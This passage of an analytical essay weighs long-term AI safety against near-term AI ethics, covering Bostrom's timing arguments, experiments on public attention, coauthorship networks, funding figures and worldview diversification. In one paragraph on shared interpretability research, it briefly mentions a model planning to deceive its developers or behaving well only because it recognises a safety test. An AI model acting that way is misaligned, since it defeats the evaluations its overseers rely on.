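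Bostrom then argues that failure is much worse than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically affect the delay by only years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a catastrophe would lose all of it and a delay of 10 million years only 1%. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth about as much as avoiding that delay. On the same assumption, Anthropic's six-week training delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by just over one in 10 billion.

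This reasoning assumes that people who might never be born count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people alive now and reaches a different answer. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

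(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140, although in nine cases out of ten everyone would die at once. Many people would refuse this gamble however good the average is. The result also depends on the cure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

There are usually options between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom assumes that waiting can make AI safer, he finds that the best delay is often zero and usually no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguing for acceleration in the present circumstances "abhorrent". In a post introducing his paper, Bostrom warns that judging the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. Even when he counts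 only existing people, he often favours a brief pause before full deployment, and research that makes the launch safer would still be valuable.

A longtermist could support building general AI to protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. But this would help only if the AI were safe. Companies also already spend enormous sums on building it because they expect customers to pay, so a donor's dollar would make very little difference to when it arrives.

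The case for artificial humanity is narrower still. It supports Byrnes's plan, which is also long-term safety work, but not a project to build a robot that feels lonely. If machines like this could suffer in vast numbers, longtermists would have a strong reason to oppose the project.

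## Whether long-horizon work harms or helps near-term ethics

The calculations in the previous section treat long-term safety and other good causes as if money spent on one had no effect on the other. Many critics think that long-horizon work actively harms near-term AI ethics. They make three separate claims:

- Attention: talk about the far future makes the public and politicians neglect harms that are happening now.
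- Money and talent: long-horizon work takes funding and researchers that near-term ethics would otherwise have had.
- Company interests: the talk helps the companies building general AI, because it makes their products sound powerful and their current conduct seem unimportant.

Any one of these can be true without the others. A foundation could move its grants from audits of hiring systems to long-term safety without changing anyone's opinion. A warning about extinction could help a company attract investors even if voters stayed as worried about privacy as before.

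### Public concern

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and directed people's concern towards imaginary digital minds. They complained that the letter did not address exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power in a few hands.

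They also thought that talk of digital minds misdirects blame. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, people who think it has a mind may blame the chatbot instead of the company that released it. This objection applies to artificial humanity as much as to general AI, and it doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. Their description of the risks as hypothetical is less convincing now that agents do some AI research.

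Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. One group read five items about existential risk, another five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

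Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
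|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
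| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the seven changes for immediate harm should have been negative. Six were positive, though only one of those was statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, so it may have been due to chance, but June was not an exact repeat because participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Overall, June participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

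These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about how people divide scarce attention. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but newspapers and parliamentary committees have limited space and time for both. Five headlines are also very little compared with years of news coverage. A harder test would let participants put ten questions to a minister, ask them to split the questions between the two kinds of risk, and repeat the exercise after months of reading.

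*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but does not show what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes made the suitably limited claim that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

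### Politicians and regulators

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes a more sophisticated argument about attention. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) attributes the problem to how longtermists compare harms. It argues that nobody can put a number on dignity or a fair hearing to match the longtermists' figures for future lives, so those concerns always rank lower. Loi and colleagues accept that near-term accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this is impossible in practice while one side uses a method that always ranks its own problem first.

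This is a fair criticism of anyone who applies strong longtermism mechanically. But people can take long-term safety seriously without counting future generations. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone alive can count that as about 400 million expected deaths and weigh it against other harms to living people. Respect for human rights is also a reason to prevent a disaster that would violate everyone's right to life.

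Loi and colleagues also describe how these priorities reach politicians. In 2022 a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed a fellow with the American senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access to an influential office, but showing that near-term ethics suffered would require comparing what the senators discussed or proposed with what they would probably have done otherwise.

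Government actions after the warnings of 2023 point in both directions. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The House of Lords later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the Lords' view but objects that even this focus on immediate harm overlooks poorer countries. Kenya, for example, had damaging misinformation campaigns before language models existed.

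AI experts do not seem to have settled on one kind of risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by 23.5% for the centralisation of power and 22.1% for disinformation. Because the question covered only five years, it may have missed the concerns of experts who worry most about the 2040s. Still, the two most common answers are hard to assign to either camp. Centralisation of power, for example, is one of the main concerns both of Gebru and colleagues and of people who fear a dictator with a superintelligence.

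### Money

Crowding out occurs when support for one kind of work reduces the support another would have had. Suppose donors give $6 million a year to near-term ethics and $4 million to long-term safety, and then decide to give long-term safety another $4 million. This crowds out near-term ethics only if some of the added money would otherwise have gone there.

| Situation | Near-term ethics | Long-term safety | Near-term share |
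|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $6 million | $4 million | 60% |
| The total stays at $10 million | $2 million | $8 million | 20% |
| The new money comes from outside AI | $6 million | $8 million | 43% |
| The same, and publicity about AI brings near-term ethics another $2 million | $8 million | $8 million | 50% |

The share going to near-term ethics falls in all three cases, but its funding falls only when the total is fixed. A shrinking share is therefore poor evidence of crowding out. More generally,

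change in near-term funding = g − c × L

where L is the new money for long-term safety, c is the fraction of it that near-term ethics would otherwise have received, and g is any extra money that the publicity attracts to near-term ethics. In the table, L is $4 million and c is 1 in the first case and 0 in the others.

It is hard to estimate c, the share of long-horizon funding that would otherwise have gone to near-term ethics. For a foundation with a fixed annual AI budget, c may be close to 1. For an effective altruist who would otherwise have funded pandemic preparedness or bednets, it is probably close to 0. Loi and colleagues point to large grants for AI safety, but we can't tell from the size of a grant what the donor would have funded instead. Researchers could ask donors about their second choices, or check whether foundations that started funding long-term safety then cut their near-term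 grants more than similar foundations did.

### Researchers

The supply of researchers is harder to expand than funding, because training a researcher takes years and each can do only one full-time job. Loi and colleagues looked at job adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and found fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. This suggests what the companies wanted at the time, but it doesn't show that the people they hired would otherwise have studied discrimination, since some might have designed advertising software.

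*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. The study collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. "Safety" here includes work on today's systems, such as preventing jailbreaks, so it is broader than long-term AI safety.

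Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking people who had written together. About 83% of the links joined two authors from the same side. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and for ethics authors the figure was 68.2%. The network was significantly more divided than versions in which they had randomly shuffled the labels or links.

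But the two sides overlap more than these percentages suggest, because 51% of the authors had work that matched both sets of keywords. The percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to only one side, so the calculation must have either left these people out or assigned them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also worry that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence reflects how co-authorship works in AI, where a few people write with many others. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5%.

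None of this shows that safety research takes people from ethics research. The two fields had almost the same number of papers, and people who rarely write together may still read each other's work. Tracking researchers' careers would be more informative. The critics would have a strong case if many researchers moved from fairness to long-term safety when new grants appeared and nobody replaced them.

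### Whom the talk serves

Loi and colleagues argue that AI companies might like to discuss superintelligence because a distant catastrophe costs them nothing now, while a rule about hiring bias or water use does. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, funding some safety research makes the company look responsible. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", made a related complaint about the 2023 letter. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation.

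Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the appeal of general AI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism (*TESCREAL*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded). Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities. Gebru and Torres connect these ideologies to eugenics and argue that they motivate much of the effort to build general AI. If they are right, long-term safety and the race to build general AI have a common source, and warnings about the machines can strengthen the belief that building them is the most important project in the world.

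Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, offers some historical evidence. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that helping create a superintelligence was the most effective way to do good. The same year James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised fellow transhumanists that they would win more support by promising safe technology and fair access to it. The emphasis later moved from building a friendly superintelligence to preventing a dangerous one, although many of the same people still hoped for the technology. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation", meaning that supporters admit a project's dangers early to protect it from criticism.

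This history shows that some ideas about AI safety came from people who wanted superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence about their motives. A doctor who hopes a new drug will work also has good reason to study its side effects, and that hope alone doesn't show that the trial is advertising. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label explains anything and describes the beliefs as only loosely connected. The label covers both longtermists who work at companies building general AI and others who want to prohibit it.

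*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms into two steps. The talk would have to increase hype and investment, and that would have to distract people from current harms. The first step is doubtful because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and the rapid development that followed alarmed people. The second does not necessarily follow, since a company with more customers also has more reason to worry about scandals that could damage its brand. However, the paper accepts that executives can create a distraction when they oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

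The policies a company asks for matter more than the fears it states. A mandatory pause would be expensive for the leading companies, so requesting one would be an odd form of advertising, though it could help a competitor that was behind. A voluntary promise to study superintelligence costs much less. Critics could test the third claim by comparing each company's warnings with its lobbying and checking whether it supports rules that would soon reduce its profits.

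### Problems they have in common

Some research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model, is useful for both near-term ethics and long-term safety. Near-term researchers want to know why a program rejected an applicant, and long-term safety researchers want to know whether a model is planning to deceive its developers. A technique that located a model's concept of race could help an auditor find out whether a hiring program used it. A similar technique might find signs that a model had recognised a safety test and was behaving well only because it was being tested.

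Accountability is another shared problem. New York's hiring auditors and the outside evaluators Amodei wants both need access to companies' models and records, and a legal right to inspect them could serve both groups. The two groups would still need different tests, because an auditor who is good at comparing selection rates may be unable to judge whether a model could help build a weapon.

Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. They also want to use ethics researchers' methods for involving the public to help decide which "human values" safety researchers should train models to follow. Joint conferences could make such projects easier, but they would not settle which field's problems should get funding first.

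Baum's proposal to regroup researchers by whether they care about AI's effects on society goes further. Baum thought that those who do, whom he calls "societalists", could cooperate in three ways:

- Norms: they could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. A researcher who learned to do so by studying medical software might later apply the same habit to general AI.
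- Technical research: they could work on problems that occur at every level of capability, such as machines that cause unintended damage while pursuing a goal.
- Policy: they could bring more technical experts into government and set up institutions that would still be useful after the technology changed.

Baum recommended emphasising near-term issues in practice because researchers and officials were already interested in them. This is sensible if the resulting norms last, but a habit of checking software for bias may not prepare someone to question whether their employer should build a superintelligence. Baum also identified projects that both sides can support, but did not explain how to divide money between the projects that only one side wants. Loi and colleagues would probably consider this second problem the one that matters.

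People can support the same policy for different reasons. One legislator might vote for mandatory incident reports because a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice, and another because a similar fault in a future system could kill millions. They can write the same law as long as they agree on what companies must report. They may disagree when the budget is too small to investigate every report, since the first will want to start with harms that have already happened and the second with unusual failures in the most capable models.

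Current harms could also make a later catastrophe more likely. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could cause cooperation to fail and leave society unable to deal with existential threats. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than an AI takeover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that short-term harms from existing AI may worsen other existential risks. It offers possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it does not show that reducing algorithmic bias is an efficient way to prevent extinction. A longtermist who accepted the argument would have more reason to protect elections and courts than to fix every faulty hiring tool.

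Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners for long-term safety may also need near-term issues, because attention to present harms can lead to concern about AI in general.

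Near-term campaigners could also lose by ignoring the future. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has mostly mocked or dismissed advanced AI and so ceded the debate to the right. For example, a union that assumes AI will never do its members' work has little reason to bargain over it until employers have already made their plans.

### The missing quadrant and resilience

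*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) divides the debate by two questions rather than by dates. The first is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The second is how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. They include many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing institutions and limit the use of AI.

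Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both sides of the debate over AI seriously. In medicine, for example, one side predicts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and the other replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could become faster while remaining safe. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They want a wide range of defences against AI's risks and consider resilience the most neglected.

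The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When malicious programs began spreading across the early internet, software companies tested their programs automatically, released better updates and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar protection for schools, hospitals and power grids, and want AI to help find their weaknesses. They recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks.

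These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. If a hospital can restore its records quickly after a cyberattack, patients benefit this year, and would still benefit if a far more capable AI carried out the attack in ten years. The need may be growing, since *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can protect against the risks.

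Kapoor and Narayanan offer a plausible reason why governments have done so little. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a restriction on AI companies affects a few firms and may need only an order from the president. They think such restrictions would gain at most a few months, because competitors catch up and anyone can download "open-weight" models. But those months could be valuable if hospitals used them to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders longer to prepare.

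Resilience leaves large parts of both problems unsolved. Better hospital security does not help a job applicant whom a program has wrongly rejected. Someone who shares Byrnes's fear of a ruthless superintelligence would want to prevent the first disaster, because there might be no one left to recover or learn from it.

### When help backfires

Safety research can make AI more capable or more popular, and either can increase the harm it does. Suppose customers give an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month and it causes harm in 2% of them, or 20 cases. Safety researchers reduce the rate to 1.5%. Customers now trust the agent more and give it 2,000 tasks, so it causes harm in 30. The agent is safer per task, but total harm has risen by half. To keep harm at 20 cases, the researchers would have had to cut the rate to 1%.

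The extra 1,000 tasks also have benefits, so this increase is not necessarily bad. The research would be more worrying if it sped up the arrival of systems nobody can control. For example, training a model to follow instructions can help it refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a better product. The company can then spend the extra revenue on building a more powerful model.

Some apparent safety gains may be almost entirely gains in capability. Larger models may score better on a test of truthfulness because they can recall more facts, even if they are just as likely to lie. Roytburg and Miller mention critics who use "safetywashing" to mean treating good benchmark results as a substitute for meeting moral standards. To check whether a new safety method does more than raise capability, researchers can compare models of similar general ability trained with and without it.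 If the models trained with it score no better on the safety test, the method probably added little safety.

How much this should worry a funder depends on what would have happened anyway. If a company would have discovered the same technique a month later, publishing it does little harm. Research that companies have little reason to fund, such as tests that might show a product is too dangerous to sell, also carries less of this risk. Near-term ethics work has the same problem on a smaller scale, because an audit that makes a hiring program fairer may persuade more employers to use it.

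Policies can have harmful side effects as well. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments would have to license AI companies and restrict open-weight models to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. These rules could further concentrate power in the few companies allowed to continue, and Gebru and colleagues already consider that concentration a harm. The rules could also prevent independent researchers from examining models for bias. Conversely, Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and how they design their models, and some of those details could help someone build a dangerous system.

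Confidential access for auditors would ease much of this conflict, because they could check a model for discrimination without publishing the details that someone building a weapon needs. It would not settle whether to release the weights of a very capable model. A company cannot take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a university without them needs the company's permission to study the model.

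## How companies and foundations divide their money

Customers and investors pay for most of the work on general AI. Foundations pay for much of the independent work on its dangers and on the harms AI does now, though these two kinds of work have different biggest funders. Hardly anyone specifically funds artificial humanity.

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of long-term AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its expected commitments for 2026 at over $1 billion. On the near-term side, ten American foundations have promised $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation,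 one of the ten. Despite its name, Humanity AI does not try to make machines human. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists two Future of Life Institute grants from 2018 that come closer to that aim.

| Activity | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building general AI | About $20.9 billion | July to September 2026 | OpenAI's revenue plus its adjusted operating loss, a rough measure of its costs, including the cost of serving customers |
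| Long-term AI safety | Over $1 billion | 2026 (expected) | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Near-term AI ethics | $500 million, or $100 million a year on average | Five years from late 2025 | Grants by Humanity AI's members, jointly and separately, including some for education and the arts |
| Artificial humanity | $350,000 | 2018 | Two grants, on moral feedback for robots and on fair cooperation |

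OpenAI's costs are about $227 million a day. At that rate, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would last between four and five days, and Humanity AI's average yearly budget would last less than 11 hours.

### What the company figures include

OpenAI costs more to run than the table suggests. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion in shares and similar pay for staff, and an operating loss differs from the cash a company uses up. The loss grew by $0.8 billion from the previous quarter, but revenue grew faster, so OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar it took in, down from $1.50.

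Anthropic is closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter. The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable because, as Dina notes, Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

Donors can do very little to speed up or slow down spending on this scale. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that price, a 1% stake costs $12.5 billion, about 12 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

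The company totals also include some spending on safety and artificial humanity. When Anthropic trains a model to follow its constitution, it uses the same staff and computers to improve the product, make it safer and give it a character, so the cost of each is hard to separate.

### The money for long-term safety

Critics of long-term safety often quote figures that are now far too low. In September 2025, Loi and colleagues cited $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a figure taken from a 2023 forum post, as evidence that the field gets outsized resources. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give a similar total of $330 million in grants by 2023, from a programme that began in 2016. Newer figures strengthen Loi and colleagues' case. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

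Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026 is more than 30 times the yearly foundation budget that Greaves and MacAskill cited in 2021, which weakens the case that the field is neglected. After that growth, an extra dollar is worth much less unless the opportunities have also improved.

Other donors are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that relies partly on best guesses, forecasts 2026 funding of $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic. Its estimates for all the funders it covers total about $1.8 billion, but this counts some money twice because some funders give to others.

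Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Epoch AI publishes data on AI's progress and economic effects, which both people worried about jobs and people worried about extinction can use.

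The foundation usually looks for projects itself instead of waiting for applications. It has also sped up its decisions, because its staff think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and new organisations need time to hire. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, the foundation approved $10 million for it 12 days after their first conversation.

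Quick decisions are sensible if advanced AI is close, but they make mistakes more likely, and funders in this field rarely find out whether a grant worked. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental campaigners, who can measure whether a river is cleaner. If no AI catastrophe happens, nobody will know which grant helped to prevent it, or whether any did. Some work may have done harm by speeding up AI development. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether its effects had been good or bad.

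Money may no longer be the main limit on the field. Coefficient Giving says that its own staff's time is its biggest constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages the organisations it supports to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, which could draw some researchers away from near-term ethics even if no foundation shifts its grants.

### What Humanity AI pays for

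Humanity AI made its first joint grants on 12 May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ten organisations received $500,000 each. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes what the money is for:

| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government |
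| Center for Democracy and Technology | Advocacy for civil rights and civil liberties |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | Accountability for digital and AI harms, and repair of them |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Policy ideas and public discussion |
| DAIR | Research with communities |
| Kinfolk Tech | Art and technology about how people remember the past |
| Partnership on AI | Joint work by academics, campaigners, companies and media |
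| Pulitzer Center | Helping journalists around the world report on AI |
| Student Defense | Guidance for colleges adopting AI, especially poorer ones |
| TechEquity | Holding the technology industry accountable for its economic effects |

Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. It will begin with discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence the way AI is built and used. These grants total $8 million, a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution alone. None of them is specifically for auditing a hiring program or a benefits system, though several recipients might do work that leads to audits.

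Humanity AI set aside a further $10 million for an open competition, which it announced on 10 September (Humanity AI, 2026). Applications closed on 21 October. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers between $75,000 and $1 million for projects lasting up to three years. The people most affected by a technology must set the project's goals and lead the work. Projects that only do research, teach people to use AI or promote particular AI tools don't qualify. A warehouse workers' group seeking $300,000 to audit the software that schedules its members' shifts would have a good chance. A university team would be unlikely to win funding for a new mathematical measure of fairness if no community leaders led the work.

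The joint grants and the competition account for only $18 million of the $500 million. The rest depends largely on what each foundation gives separately to causes that fit Humanity AI's five areas: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The MacArthur Foundation has announced $10 million of its own, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security, $2 million for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics, and $1 million to measure AI's effects on the economy. The founders describe the $500 million as new investment, but some members already supported this kind of work, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which grants those members would have made anyway.

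Even if all $500 million is new, Coefficient Giving's yearly spending on safety is about ten times as large. The overall funding gap between the two fields is probably smaller, because near-term ethics also gets money from universities, governments and companies that must comply with the law.

### Splitting money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving follows a policy called worldview diversification, so it doesn't put all its money into long-term safety, even though some of its staff might calculate that this would do the most good. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Worldview Diversification* that many comparisons between causes depend on very debatable questions. For example, some people think a chicken's welfare hardly matters, while others think it matters at least 1% to 10% as much as a human's. A worldview is a set of answers to such questions.

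Suppose a foundation is 99% sure that strong longtermism is wrong. If the theory is right, $100 spent on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as $100 spent on antimalarial bednets, according to the cautious estimate in the section on putting the long term first. Even if safety research is worthless on every other view, its expected value is still 1% of 4,000, or 40 times that of bednets. A foundation that maximised expected value would therefore give everything to safety, despite being almost certain that the theory behind that choice is wrong.

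Under worldview diversification, a foundation first divides its money into what *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization* calls "buckets", one for each worldview. It then spends each bucket on whatever does the most good by that worldview's standards. If it split $100 million evenly between two worldviews, it might spend $50 million from the longtermist bucket on AI safety and $50 million from the other on bednets.

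The best argument against this policy appears in Coefficient Giving's newer version of *Worldview Diversification*. An investor who knew which share would rise most would buy only that one, and a foundation that knew which worldview was right should fund only that one. Investors who don't know spread their money to avoid ruin, but the 2016 version of *Worldview Diversification* admits that a foundation has less reason to fear failure, since failing to do good won't bankrupt it. The case for splitting the money therefore depends heavily on how unsure the foundation is about which worldview is right.

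A critic can reply that expected value already accounts for uncertainty, as the 1% in the example did. But that calculation also assumed that good done according to different worldviews can be measured in the same units. There is no obvious exchange rate between a chicken's suffering and the existence of a person in the year 50,000. Splitting the budget avoids having to choose one, but the foundation still has to decide the size of each bucket, which the policy doesn't specify.

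The foundation Coefficient Giving expects to commit about as much to AI safety in 2026 as to global health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In December 2025 it committed $175 million to those programmes for 2026, and it later made a one-off increase to $1 billion.

Near-term AI ethics fits badly into either bucket. A hiring audit, for example, may be quite good by both standards but never the best by either. Such an audit would do better in a bucket based on the view that society's first duty is to repair injustices it has caused, if the foundation chooses to have one.

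### Small grants for humanlike qualities

The Future of Life Institute's 2018 grants came from the $10 million Elon Musk had pledged three years earlier. The institute asked for research on making general AI beneficial and robust, so that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and divided $2 million among ten projects. The two largest grants, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter's mathematical work on controlling general AI. Another $224,747 went to The Anh Han for research on how to make competitors in an AI race keep to safety agreements.

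Two of the smaller grants dealt with qualities that resemble a conscience. Peter Stone received $200,000 for a project on using teamwork and moral feedback to make robots behave safely, and Josh Tenenbaum received $150,000 for "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation". Neither project's title mentions feeling. The two grants make up 17.5% of the money. Both were part of a safety programme, so they fit the argument that a conscience makes machines safer.

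A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation came closer to addressing feeling in machines, but it did not pay anyone to build it. The grant, described in *Transformations of the Human*, supported a Berggruen Institute programme that placed philosophers and social scientists in AI laboratories from 2019 to 2022. One participant, Jacob Browning, asked what it would mean to program "a computer that cares". He planned to observe engineers at MIT and New York University and record how they discussed caring, even if they decided it was technically impossible. This could show what engineers mean by the word, which would help anyone who later tried to build such a computer or prevent one from being built.

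Some newer funding goes toward protecting machines that might feel. Longview has a Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its interests. A donor to these causes could easily want nobody to build a machine that suffers, so growth in this funding should not count as support for artificial humanity.

### Two camps and their donors

Campos and Schiff find it odd that the long-term safety movement has had better relations with AI companies than with AI ethics researchers, whose goals are closer to its own. Money is part of the explanation. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety group that began as the Singularity Institute. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor. Musk, who funded the Future of Life Institute's grants, also helped found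 OpenAI in 2015.

Competition for attention and funding turned a disagreement about priorities into resentment. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned about AI's dangers, some ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted two years earlier, when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on language models.

Campos and Schiff suggest that safety campaigners could learn from Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with little money. Spira threatened companies such as Revlon with bad publicity and also talked to their employees about what to change. Safety groups have plenty of contacts inside AI companies but less experience putting public pressure on them, which many ethics groups could help with.

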